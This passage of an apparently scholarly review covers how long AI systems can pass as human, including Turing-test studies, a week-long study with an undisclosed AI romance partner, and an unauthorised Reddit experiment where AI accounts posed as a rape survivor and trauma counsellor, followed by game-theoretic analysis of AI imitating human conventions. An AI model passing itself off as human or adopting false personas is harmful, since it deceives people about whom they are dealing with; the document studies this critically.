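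Knowledge of the target population seems to help more than knowledge of AI. The undergraduates, who were judging fellow students, chose Llama over the real person in 45% of games, compared with 65% for the online workers. They still chose GPT-4.5 69% of the time. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 experiment with rock climbers in which the model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Research on impersonating individuals shows a similar pattern. Wellyanto and colleagues report that, in the Individual Turing Test, current methods failed to fool a person's acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

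A surgeon judging a newcomer to the hospital is more like the climbers than the online workers. Surgeons share skills they learned through practice, which written records describe poorly. Results from text chats between strangers therefore probably overstate how long an AI could pass as a member of such a group.

### A week with an undisclosed partner

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a paper about romance scams, reports one of the longest blinded comparisons. Volunteers signed up for a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted two partners, a person and an AI, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers did not know that an AI was involved. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished.

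At the end of the week, participants reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the person and felt more connected to it. They also sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. The difference was not statistically significant on two other scales, for reliability and trust online. Part of the AI's advantage may have arisen because the human partners were university staff who did this as part of their work.

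Some participants at times doubted that their partner was human, usually because the AI seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write his answers and believed the reply. When the AI made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name, people accepted ordinary excuses.

The researchers then revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. The paper attributes this to hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome reinterpret earlier oddities as clear signs. Hindsight bias can explain why the signs seemed obvious afterwards, but not why participants chose the right partner. If all 22 had been guessing, the chance of 20 or more being right would be less than one in ten thousand. By the end of the week, participants evidently had enough evidence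 to tell the partners apart but had lacked a reason to use it.

We don't know on which day the participants could first have identified the AI, because nobody asked them earlier. The researchers could have measured how quickly the evidence built up by telling a few participants each day that one partner was an AI and asking them which one. The final task was also easier than recognising an AI unaided, because participants knew that exactly one partner was a machine and had a person to compare it with.

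No published study seems to have measured recognition of an undisclosed AI partner over months. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* ended its experiment after seven days on ethical grounds, to limit participants' emotional attachment to a partner who was deceiving them. A longer study could avoid most of the deception by telling people at the start that some partners are AIs, without saying which. But it would then measure how people recognise an AI when they are already looking for one.

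### Field trials in which nobody was asked

A longer experiment took place on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-generated replies there from dozens of accounts (Willison, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The team posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, and read each one before it appeared.

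The researchers measured how often the comments changed people's minds, using an award that forum users give for this. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports the draft's estimate that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's. But measuring persuasion doesn't show whether anyone recognised the AI. A user who suspected a comment could have ignored it or avoided the account afterwards, and neither would have counted as recognition. The comments were also spread over many discussions with different people, so the four months were not one long interaction.

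According to a copy of 404 Media's article posted on the Administrata forum, Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers created, meaning that Reddit hid the accounts' posts without notifying them. The filters may have reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to their writing. We therefore can't conclude that the AI passed as human for four months, or that Reddit recognised it as an AI.

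The experiment caused an outcry because the users had not consented. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a post by Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The researchers replied that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the forum without experimenting on anyone.

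The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers later decided not to publish the results. The week-long study also deceived its participants, but they had agreed to be in a study. An ethics board had approved the deception, and participants learned the truth at the end and could have their data deleted.

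### When actions give an agent away

In most video games, an agent has to pass as human through how it moves and acts. The 2K BotPrize contest applied a Turing test to programs playing the shooting game Unreal Tournament, and the Mario AI Championship did the same for a platform game. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) mentions both but points out that tests with human judges are hard to run at scale. It proposes training a program to estimate how human-like an agent's movement is, so developers don't have to recruit people for each test.

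In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) collected hundreds of judgements from people who watched videos of a person and an AI agent navigating a game. The judges could not tell the researchers' new agent from the person, but they could recognise the simpler agents used for comparison. This shows that an agent's movements alone can reveal it, and that a better agent can pass as human at least briefly.

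These judges were spectators. A partner has to adapt to what the agent does, loses points when the agent makes a mistake, and can try something unexpected to see how it responds. But a partner is also busy with the task and may pay less attention to whether the agent moves like a person. The cooperation experiments with Overcooked and Hanabi measured scores, not how soon people would have noticed an undisclosed AI.

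### What people notice, and what misleads them

The signs people rely on most are often poor evidence. Language was the most common reason people gave for their verdicts in Jones and Bergen's tests, and half the participants in the Finnish test began by judging it, for example by treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Participants in the Finnish test who judged by language were wrong more often than right. Those who looked for a self, with memories and tastes, did slightly better than chance. Those who asked about the known limits of language models seemed to do better still, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

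The most accurate verdicts there were based on how a witness handled questions, such as always answering with another question, or on whether it lacked knowledge that any AI would have. The habit of asking questions also appears in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, where 68% of contributions from an AI without an assigned character contained a question, compared with 54% from an AI with an assigned character. These signs are easier to see over many exchanges than in one, because a single question in reply is ordinary.

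Interrogators were most often right when they wrote something strange or tried to override the AI's instructions. Such messages may put a model in situations its training data rarely cover, as a surgeon could by changing pace unexpectedly. But Jones and Bergen caution that the people who sent them may simply have been better interrogators.

Questions about common human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least useful for recognising an AI. A model can learn about these experiences from a great deal of writing. This fits the experiment with climbers, where the model failed on experiences particular to one group.

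### Observed times and predicted times

Liu estimated from the two-minute game that each token provides 0.01 to 0.03 units of evidence, which allows a rough comparison of these results with the theory. In the 15-minute tests, each witness sent about 11 messages. If a message averaged 15 tokens, the interrogator received about 165 tokens from the AI, containing between 1.7 and 5 units of evidence. With that much evidence, the interrogator should be right at least 80% of the time, but interrogators were right 41% of the time with GPT-5 and 44% with Llama.

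The message length is an assumption and the models are newer than those in the two-minute game, but the gap is too wide for a small correction to close. Slow learning alone can't explain it either, because a slow judge would still be right more than half the time. This supports Sempere's objection to the slowdown factor. People may have had the evidence without using it, as in the experiment by Yan and colleagues.

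The week-long study suggests that people's starting beliefs matter as much as the evidence. Suppose a participant initially thought that one in a hundred online partners was an AI, or odds of 1 to 99. The announcement that exactly one of the two partners was an AI would raise those odds to even, a 99-fold increase. An ideal observer would need about 125 rounds against the previous section's 90% imitator to gain that much evidence.

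Starting beliefs also vary widely. *RealityTest* (2026) surveyed a representative UK sample of 503 people, of whom 301 recalled having been unsure whether they were dealing with an AI or a person. If such doubts become more common, people will find undisclosed AIs sooner, but they will also accuse more real people, as most participants did in the discussion groups that had no AI. To learn how long an imitation lasts, a builder therefore needs to measure partners who expect an AI separately from those who don't.

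The surgeons belong to neither group, because they already know their colleague is a machine. None of these experiments timed how long people take to notice that a known AI doesn't behave like one of them. Surgeons may notice this much sooner than a stranger in a chat would recognise an AI, because working at the wrong pace affects the operation.

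## How much cooperation is lost when imitation fails

The amount of cooperation lost when the AI slips depends mostly on whether the partner overlooks the slip or abandons the convention for good. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove how large the loss can be in populations with different habits, and how many demonstrations an AI would need to avoid it. Their worst cases are severe but involve conventions that are probably more arbitrary than most human ones.

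### Measuring the loss

The paper's payoffs for a pair of surgeons make the definitions easier to follow. The first number in each cell is the experienced surgeon's payoff and the second is the inexperienced surgeon's.

| | Inexperienced works fast | Inexperienced works at a balanced pace | Inexperienced works cautiously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced works fast | 4, 2 | 5, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Experienced works at a balanced pace | 5, 4 | 6, 6 | 4, 5 |
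| Experienced works cautiously | 3, 3 | 4, 5 | 7, 7 |

A player's *external regret* is how much more the best single action would have earned against the moves the partner actually made:

R_ext = max over a of Σ [G(a, b_t) − G(a_t, b_t)]

The sum runs over all T rounds, a_t and b_t are the player's and the partner's actions in round t, and G is the player's payoff. Suppose that in ten operations the experienced surgeon works cautiously six times and at a balanced pace four times. The inexperienced surgeon, who always works at a balanced pace, earns 6 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 54. Working cautiously every time would have earned 6 × 7 + 4 × 5 = 62, so the regret is 8, or 0.8 per operation.

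*Consistency* means that R_ext/T is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whoever the partner is. ε is the maximum loss allowed per round, and δ is the maximum probability of exceeding it. All payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Consistent players can still do badly together. If both surgeons always work at a balanced pace, neither has any regret, because no other pace would have earned more against a balanced partner. Yet each gets 6 when both could have had 7. *Compatibility* rules this out by comparing the pair with a *Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium*, the formal name for what earlier sections called an efficient equilibrium. Two players are compatible if, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is such an equilibrium σ* for which both players i satisfy

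(1/T) Σ [G_i(σ*) − G_i(a_t, b_t)] ≤ ε

In the surgeons' game, the only efficient equilibrium is for both surgeons to work cautiously. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call a population *socially intelligent* if its members are consistent and any two of them are compatible.

They judge the AI by its partner's payoff, because the AI is there to help. Its *altruistic regret* is

R_alt = Σ [G_partner(σ*) − G_partner(a_t, b_t)]

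where σ* is now the efficient equilibrium that pays the partner least. Suppose the AI takes the experienced surgeon's place, wrongly assumes that its colleague is experienced too, and works fast every time. The colleague's best reply is a balanced pace, which earns 4 when the benchmark is 7. The altruistic regret is 3 per operation, even though the colleague is making the best of the situation.

### How members check each other

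In this model, the handshake takes up the first k rounds, when each member plays a sequence that signals its type. The two members then play the efficient equilibrium that the population has already settled on for their pair of types. A member switches to a safe strategy for all remaining rounds if its partner's opening matches no known type, or if its own regret later passes a threshold.

Members watch their regret because a single action often can't show that a partner is an outsider. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, explain that if the agreed equilibrium is a mixed strategy, a partner who follows it will sometimes play each of several actions, so none of those actions is evidence of cheating. The regret threshold also has to allow for bad luck. According to a lemma in the hospital paper, a threshold of about 27 in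 expected regret over 100 rounds keeps the chance of a false alarm between two honest members to 5%. An outsider could therefore reduce a member's total payoff by about a quarter of the largest possible total without being detected. Over 10,000 rounds, the same lemma puts this undetected loss at less than 3%.

The safe strategy is called *multiplicative weights*. The member gives every action a weight, increases the weights of actions that would have done well against the partner's last move, and chooses actions at random in proportion to their weights. With three actions and 100 rounds, its expected regret is at most 7.4, or 0.074 per round, against any partner. This strategy keeps the member fairly safe, but the member no longer tries to reach the efficient equilibrium with the partner.

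Theorem 3.5 in the hospital paper is meant to confirm that members who follow this procedure are socially intelligent. As printed, it guarantees nothing, because its tolerance ε is larger than any possible loss. No player can lose more than 1 per round, but ε includes the term √((T − k)/2 · ln(1/δ)), which is about 11.6 for 90 rounds after the handshake and a risk of 5%.

The term looks like a limit on total regret that should have been divided by the number of rounds. Dividing it gives 0.13, which brings ε to about 0.50 for three actions, not counting the loss from the handshake itself. This is still a weak guarantee, but ε falls to about 0.05 over 10,000 rounds. The same slip appears in the 2024 version of the paper and in one theorem of its 2023 forerunner. Another theorem in the forerunner avoids it by using a more lenient standard of regret, so there is little reason to doubt that such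 populations can exist.

### Partners who protect themselves but do not coordinate

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues first consider populations that are consistent but not compatible. They prove (Theorem 4.3) that with some of these populations the AI suffers a constant altruistic regret per round, however many demonstrations it has. The proof uses two games, and the AI does not know which one it is in.

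| | Game 1, partner plays A | Game 1, partner plays B | Game 2, partner plays A | Game 2, partner plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI plays A | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 4 |
| AI plays B | 3, 4 | 1, 4 | 3, 2 | 1, 2 |

Each player's payoff depends only on what the other does. This is similar to two surgeons leaving each other handover notes, where A is a long note and B is a short one. The AI, as one of the surgeons, always prefers to receive long notes. Its colleague prefers to receive short notes in the first game and long ones in the second, but the notes the colleague writes affect only the AI. A colleague who writes short notes every day therefore has no regret in either game and reveals nothing about which notes they prefer to receive.

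In a population where everyone does this, the records contain only short notes. The records in this model also list everyone's type, but that doesn't help the AI, because people of different types behave identically and the AI isn't told its new colleague's type. The AI's own payoffs are the same in both games, so it can't work out the answer from those either. If the games are equally common, whatever the AI does will be wrong half the time. The partner loses 2 points with each mistake, or an average of 1 point per round out of a possible 4.

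The AI could copy these people perfectly by writing short notes, and its colleague would be as well off as with another person, since the people don't satisfy each other's preferences either. The loss is therefore not really a failure of imitation, and it appears only in comparison with an efficient equilibrium that this population never reaches. A real AI could also ask its colleague which kind of note to write, while the players in this model can communicate only through their actions.

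The result also depends on the definition of efficiency. In the 2024 version, Loftin and colleagues counted an equilibrium as efficient unless another one was better for both players. Under that definition, the outcome where the partner gets 2 is efficient, because the alternative where the partner gets 4 is no better for the AI. The partner would then get 2 in the worst efficient equilibrium, and never gets less than that in these games, so the AI's regret could not rise above zero.

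### Partners who coordinate but may never forgive

Compatible members do well with each other, but compatibility doesn't limit how they treat someone who makes a mistake. A member may use a *grim trigger*, a strategy of punishing the partner until the end of the game after one wrong action. An AI that works with such members has to imitate one of them without error.

Theorem 4.4 gives a lower bound on the AI's expected loss in that case. It is based on a game in which each player has N actions. The first N − 1 give the player a payoff of 1 and the last gives 0, whatever the partner does. For k − 1 rounds, each member of the population plays a code made up of actions with a payoff of 1. In round k, each must answer the other's code with the action that the population's *authentication function* assigns to it. A member who receives a wrong answer plays the action with a payoff of 0 for the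 remaining T − k rounds. Two genuine members always answer correctly and get the full payoff, so they are perfectly compatible.

The AI has to learn the function from K recorded episodes. The function is arbitrary, so the recorded codes and their answers don't help the AI predict the answer to a new code. If its partner's code is new, the AI can only guess among N − 1 answers, and it is wrong with probability (N − 2)/(N − 1). Its expected loss is this probability multiplied by the chance that the code is new and by the number of rounds left.

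The chance of meeting a new code depends on how common each code is. Each episode shows two codes with their answers, one from each player, so the records contain 2K examples. As in the proof by Rajaraman and colleagues for imitation in general, the population can make all codes but one rare. Suppose each rare code has probability 1/(2K + 1). The chance that a particular rare code is missing from the records is (1 − 1/(2K + 1))^(2K), which is at least 1/e, or 37%. There are (N − 1)^(k−1) − 1 rare codes, so the chance of meeting a new one is at least ((N − 1)^(k−1) − 1)/(e(2K + 1)). When there are too many codes for each to have that probability, the population can spread them more evenly, and the chance of meeting a new one is still at least 1/(2e). Putting the parts together gives

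E[R_alt] ≥ (T − k)/e · (N − 2)/(N − 1) · min{1/2, ((N − 1)^(k−1) − 1)/(2K + 1)}

With five actions, ten rounds of authentication and 100 rounds in all, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 codes. The middle column of the table gives the minimum loss from the theorem. The last column gives the expected loss with a simpler population, in which every code is equally common.

| Recorded episodes (K) | Minimum expected loss from Theorem 4.4 | Expected loss if all codes are equally common |
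|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12.4 | 62.5 |
| 100,000 | 12.4 | 31.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.25 | 0.03 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.33 | practically 0 |

These are losses out of a possible 90 after the handshake. With few records, the theorem gives a smaller loss than the simpler population, with which an AI that had 10,000 episodes would lose 62.5. With a million episodes, the theorem gives the larger loss, because the population in its proof has codes just rare enough to be missing from a collection of that size, whereas a million episodes contain nearly all of the simpler population's 262,144 equally common codes. Each row of the middle column may need a different population, so the column does not show how the loss with one population changes as the AI gathers more data.

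The main result is that the number of episodes the AI needs grows with k, the number of rounds authentication takes. To bring the minimum loss down to one round's payoff, the AI needs about 3.3 million episodes when authentication takes ten rounds and 12.9 million when it takes eleven. This theorem gives the number of episodes an AI may need, whereas Lemma 5.2 in the same paper gives a number that is enough for a good imitation. Loftin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that the AI must see every joint history of the opening, which would be about 95 trillion histories in this example. The published argument gives a much lower requirement because it counts only one player's codes.

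The theorem is worded slightly too strongly. It describes a single population that defeats every possible AI, but an AI that happened to have the right authentication function built in would succeed with that population. The argument supports the weaker claim that for every learning method there is some population with which it fails. Rajaraman and colleagues state their own result in this order, with the learning method first and the population second.

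### Whether forgiveness would be enough

Loftin and Oliehoek's *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* examines whether an AI could do without most of these demonstrations if its partner forgave mistakes, since it could then find out what works by trying. Their learner has no demonstrations. It knows the payoffs of a game that repeats forever, but not its partner's strategy. They compare its average payoff with what it would have received by always playing the best single action, given how the partner would have reacted.

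A learner cannot recover from a mistake with a partner who uses a grim trigger. For example, the learner might face either of two partners. One gives the learner a payoff of 2 per round as long as the learner always plays the first action, and the other does the same for the second action. After a single wrong choice, either partner gives only 1 per round forever. The learner must choose before it has any information about which partner it faces, so the best average payoff it can guarantee is 1.5.

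Loftin and Oliehoek then rule out such partners. They require the partner to be *open-ended*, which means that if the learner settles on an action for good, its long-run average payoff depends only on that action, so no earlier mistake does lasting harm. They still prove that for every learning algorithm there is an open-ended partner with whom it does worse than the best single action. With N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at least about ½((N − 2)/N)² per round, which is 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten.

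The learner never knows how long to keep playing an action before giving up on it. Suppose both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If the learner tries things out for a while and then settles on one action, the partner can act at random until the learner has almost certainly settled, and afterwards match only the action that the learner was least likely to choose. If the learner never stops trying alternatives, the partner can act at random until the learner has kept to one action for longer than it usually does, and then start to match it. The learner nearly always gives up too early, although keeping to any action for long enough would have earned the full payoff.

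The proof assumes an unrealistic partner, one that knows the learner's algorithm and plans around it. For some algorithms, the partner's strategy may be one that no computer could carry out. The game also never ends. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that a partner adapts only when it has a reason to. For example, a partner that is sure the learner will always play one action gains nothing by preparing to punish another, so it would choose the simpler strategy without the threat. Their proof still shows that forgiveness alone is not enough, and that a learner needs either demonstrations or some knowledge of its partner's goals.

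### Partners who protect themselves and coordinate

Members of a socially intelligent population would not give up their own payoff to punish an outsider, because their strategies must be consistent. This rules out the punishment used in Theorem 4.4, but the AI still has to pass the test. For Theorem 4.5, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues combine an authentication code with games like the ones about handover notes. Members who answer correctly exchange their types and give each other what they want. If the AI answers incorrectly, its partner falls back on a consistent strategy that reveals nothing about the partner's type, and the AI has to spend the rest of the interaction guessing what its partner wants.

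The loss grows at least in proportion to

(T − k) · min{1/2, (N^(k−2) − 1)/(2K + 1)}

with a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. The loss per round can be smaller than in Theorem 4.4, since a partner whose wishes the AI has to guess may still get something. But the amount of data that the AI may need again grows exponentially with the length of the code.

Members can no longer make the code as long as they like, because they may fall short by only ε per round on average. This limits authentication to about Tε rounds. The theorem requires k to be at least Tε and the proof requires k − 1 to be at most Tε, so k is about Tε + 1. With five actions, 100 rounds and a tolerance of 0.1, the code takes about 11 rounds and has nearly two million possibilities. With a tolerance of 0.03, it takes about four rounds and has only 25 possibilities, which an AI could learn from a small archive.

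A population that insists on good results from the start is therefore easier to join than one that has time for a long ritual. But a longer relationship leaves more room for ritual. At a tolerance of 0.1, 1,000 rounds would allow codes of about 100 rounds, and the number of possible codes would have 70 digits. An AI can avoid part of this problem by imitating only briefly and then relying on its partner's consistency.

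### Whether human conventions work like codes

The codes are a device for the proofs. The 2023 paper by Loftin and colleagues pointed out that a "secret code" can be added to the beginning of any socially intelligent population's interactions. This shows that the definitions permit such populations, but it does not show that people form them. The theorems require conventions in which knowing some answers does not help with others, a wrong answer has lasting consequences, and members hardly ever give wrong answers themselves.

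People would have trouble with the first of these, because no surgeon could memorise 262,144 unrelated answers. A hospital would need a rule that it could teach. Suppose the paying actions are numbered 0 to 3, and the correct answer is the remainder when a weighted sum of the code's nine actions, plus a constant, is divided by 4. There are about a million such rules. If all codes are equally common, each recorded answer eliminates at least half of the wrong rules on average, so about 30 answers, from 15 episodes, would almost certainly identify the right one. An AI that knew what sort of rule to look for could learn this convention almost at once, although the code is just as long as before.

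A surgeon would not work badly for 90 operations to punish a colleague, but the hospital could withdraw the AI after one serious error. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues mention this possibility. Withdrawal would be as final for the AI's builder as a grim trigger, but the surgeon would lose much less than in Theorem 4.4 because a human colleague could replace the AI.

Human error is a strong argument against strict codes. If two surgeons each make a mistake in 1% of rounds, at least one of them will make a mistake in 18% of ten-round handshakes. A population that treated every mistake as proof of an outsider would keep rejecting its own members. Real conventions must tolerate some errors, and accepting several answers makes them easier for an AI to satisfy. In 2023, Loftin and colleagues asked how well socially intelligent populations can withstand random errors, but left the question open.

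It is also unclear whether people are consistent. Loftin and colleagues thought it unlikely that most real agents, including humans, would use a method that guarantees low external regret against every possible partner. They considered it more realistic that people predict their partner's behaviour from what the partner has done before, and choose the best response to that prediction. Someone who does this will do well with a steady partner but can do badly with one who keeps changing. Their view is a judgement rather than an experimental finding, but if it is right, real populations satisfy a weaker assumption than the one behind the more favourable results.

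### Cooperation that the theory does not count

In the prisoner's dilemma, the benchmark is low. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, so it is the only efficient equilibrium, and it pays each player 1. Two people who defect in every round therefore count as compatible, even though they would each get 2 if they both cooperated.

Consistency directly limits cooperation. Whatever the partner does, a player gets 1 less by cooperating in a round than by defecting, so each act of cooperation adds 1 to external regret, or a third when payoffs are rescaled to between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, a consistent player can therefore cooperate in at most 30 of 100 rounds. Two tit-for-tat players would cooperate in all 100, so they are compatible but not consistent.

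Suppose an AI replaces one of these tit-for-tat players and always defects. Its partner gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 99 instead of the 200 it got when both players cooperated. The partner loses 101 points, but the AI's altruistic regret is only 1, because the partner would have got 100 under the benchmark of mutual defection. An AI could therefore end all cooperation in such a population with almost no altruistic regret.

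This happens because external regret takes the partner's actions as fixed, even though a tit-for-tat player would have acted differently towards someone who cooperated. The standard that Loftin and Oliehoek used in 2022 accounts for the partner's reaction, so it would reward a learner for keeping up cooperation. However, no learner can meet that standard with every partner.

The difference does not matter in the surgeons' game, where neither surgeon gains by abandoning the best outcome. It would matter if each surgeon were tempted to leave the tiring part of every operation to the other, and did their share only to keep the other from stopping.

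## Imitating for a short time, then committing to one strategy

An AI that has to copy people for a whole interaction may need more demonstrations than anyone could collect. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues therefore propose that it copy them for only the first T̃ rounds, then commit to one strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, for the rest. From then on, the partner adapts to the AI. This imitate-then-commit approach relies on the partner's consistency, which keeps the partner's regret low even against an obvious outsider.

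### From the opening rounds to a commitment

The procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, has four steps:

1. Follow the imitation policy for T̃ rounds.
2. For each pair of actions, work out z_ij, the share of those rounds in which the AI played i and the partner played j.
3. Draw one of the partner's actions, j, at random. Its probability is z_j, the share of rounds in which the partner played it.
4. In every remaining round, choose actions at random in the proportions the AI used when the partner was playing j, which are x_j(i) = z_ij / z_j.

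Suppose the AI takes the place of the experienced surgeon and works with an inexperienced colleague. In 20 operations, both worked cautiously 16 times and both worked at a balanced pace three times. Once, the AI worked fast while the colleague worked at a balanced pace. With probability 0.8, the AI draws "cautious" and commits to working cautiously, because it was cautious whenever the colleague was. Otherwise it draws "balanced" and commits to the mix it used when the colleague worked at a balanced pace, which is balanced three times in four and fast one time in four. The table uses the surgeons' payoffs from the previous section to show the payoffs the colleague can then get per operation.

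| Colleague's pace | AI always cautious | AI balanced 3/4, fast 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 | 3.5 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5.5 |
| Cautious | 7 | 4.5 |

The colleague's best replies give payoffs of 7 and 5.5, for an average of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 6.7. The colleague's average in the opening was also (16 × 7 + 3 × 6 + 1 × 4)/20 = 6.7, compared with 7 in the best equilibrium.

Simpler rules than the random draw can do worse. If the AI committed to its overall mix from the opening (80% cautious, 15% balanced and 5% fast), the colleague's best reply would earn only 6.5, because the colleague could no longer match the AI's pace from one operation to the next.

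Committing to whatever the pair did most often would earn the colleague 7 here, but it can fail in other cases. Suppose the AI and its colleague are surgeons who prefer different techniques. If both use A, the AI gets 2 and the colleague gets 1. If both use B, the AI gets 1 and the colleague gets 2. If they differ, both get 0. In 20 operations they use A together 12 times and B together eight times, so the colleague averages 1.4. If the AI then committed to A, the more common technique, the colleague would get only 1 in every later operation. With the random draw, the colleague still gets 1.4 on average.

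That average is over draws, but each colleague has only one draw. In the first example, one colleague in five gets at most 5.5 per operation for the rest of the collaboration.

Algorithm 1 never estimates the partner's private type, although Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe the opening as a time to learn it. The algorithm needs only the counts, so it works even if the AI has no idea what its partner wants, but it cannot deliberately choose the better commitment. In the doctoral thesis *Multi-Agent Autonomous Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Bandyopadhyay (2025) sketches a version that estimates the type and then computes the best strategy to commit to. Bandyopadhyay also notes that this approach is limited because people may cooperate very well without ever revealing their full types.

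### What the theorem guarantees

The main step of the proof is short. After the AI has drawn j, the partner could simply play j in every round. This would earn, on average, what the partner earned in the opening rounds in which it played j. Averaging over the possible draws gives the partner's average payoff for the whole opening, and a best reply earns at least as much:

Σ_j z_j · max_b G(x_j, b) ≥ Σ_j z_j · G(x_j, j) = Σ_ij z_ij · G(i, j)

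G is the partner's payoff, with the AI's action or mix written first. So if the partner replies well, the commitment preserves, on average, what the opening achieved. The opening goes well if the AI imitates accurately and members of the population are compatible. In the 2024 version, Loftin and colleagues write that after the switch the partner can keep to the current joint strategy or move to a better one.

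Theorem 5.3 adds up everything that can go wrong. With payoffs between 0 and 1,

expected altruistic regret per round ≤ δ(K) + ε₁ + δ₁ + ((T − T̃)/T) · (ε₀ + δ₀)

The first term, δ(K), bounds the imitation error over T̃ rounds after learning from K episodes. In the opening, two members of the population fall short of an efficient equilibrium by at most ε₁ per round, except with probability δ₁. The partner's regret is at most ε₀ per round over all T rounds, except with probability δ₀.

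Suppose an interaction lasts 100 rounds, five of them imitation, with an imitation error of 0.1 and all four tolerances at 0.05. The bound is then 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.295, so the partner would lose at most about 30% of the largest possible payoff. This guarantee is weak, but imitating for all 100 rounds provides none. With two actions, the formula for imitation error requires about 10⁶⁶ episodes to hold the error to 0.1 over 100 rounds, compared with 3 million over five rounds. With any archive that could exist, the bound for full imitation is therefore higher than 1, the most a partner can lose.

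### How long to imitate

If T̃ is too short, the AI commits to a strategy based on how the pair behaved while still getting to know each other, before they settled into good play. For example, suppose the AI signals that it is experienced by working cautiously for two operations, at a balanced pace for two, and fast for two, while its colleague stays cautious. From the seventh operation on, both work cautiously.

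An AI that stopped imitating after six operations would commit to using each pace a third of the time, in effect repeating the handshake in random order, and the colleague's best reply would earn 5. The best reply would earn 6.4 if the AI imitated for 20 operations, and 6.8 if it imitated for 60. The colleague loses 12 points in total to the handshake, and a longer period of imitation spreads that loss over more operations. A designer who knew where the handshake ended could leave it out of the count.

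If T̃ is too long, there is not enough data. The next table shows both effects for a game of 100 rounds with two actions and 10 million recorded episodes. The handshake takes one round and earns no payoff. Members then do as well as possible, so their average shortfall ε₁ is 1/T̃. The other three tolerances are 0.05.

| Rounds of imitation (T̃) | Shortfall from the handshake (ε₁) | Bound on imitation error, δ(K) | Bound on regret per round |
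|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 1.03 |

Imitating for five rounds is the best choice here, and at seven rounds the guarantee is lost. Each extra round multiplies the imitation error by nearly five, so a much larger archive would lengthen the best imitation period only slightly. By the same formula, imitating the 20 operations in the surgeons' example would require about 10²⁴ episodes. A network that generalises well would need fewer, so a designer would have to find the right imitation length, T̃, by testing.

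### A partner who knows, and still responds sensibly

After round T̃, the AI no longer has to pass for a member of the population, but it still needs a partner who keeps choosing good replies to its actions. In the thesis, an AI cannot imitate a person perfectly forever, and its partner will eventually realise this and may then turn hostile. The thesis assumes only that the partner will keep acting rationally in their own interest. The next section considers whether people behave this way with an AI.

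Bandyopadhyay illustrates the idea with a factory that buys new robots to work beside old ones whose maker has gone out of business. The old robots freeze when they meet the new ones. They normally exchange patterns of blinking lights, and each robot's pattern depends on its partner's. The engineers can copy the patterns for a while, but copying them indefinitely would take an impractical amount of data. Then they find that the old contract requires the robots to keep 99% of their best performance under any common failure, including broken lights. This requirement corresponds to consistency in the theorem. It lets the engineers stop copying and run the tests for longer, because the old robots will treat the new robots' lights as broken and adapt.

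Imitating only during the opening shortens the time for which detection matters. If the total variation distance over the opening is 0.1, even an ideal observer who has watched all of it could do little better than guess whether the player is an imitator. The switch to one strategy may be obvious, since no surgeon in the records suddenly stops responding to a colleague. Under the theorem, an obvious switch does no harm as long as the partner keeps playing.

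Real partners can leave, but the theorem assumes that all T rounds take place. Çelikok and colleagues note that a partner's safe strategy may be to disengage the AI permanently, as Alice did with her assistant. A colleague who can get 7 with another surgeon has a good reason to ask for one when the AI's commitment gives them at most 5.5.

Research on learning in games offers some independent support for committing. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied a player who faces a learner whose regret per round shrinks towards zero in long games. The *Stackelberg value* is the most the player could earn by announcing a mixed strategy first and letting the other player choose a best reply. They proved that, under mild conditions, the player can get arbitrarily close to this value per round by playing a suitable fixed mixed strategy, whatever algorithm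 the learner uses.

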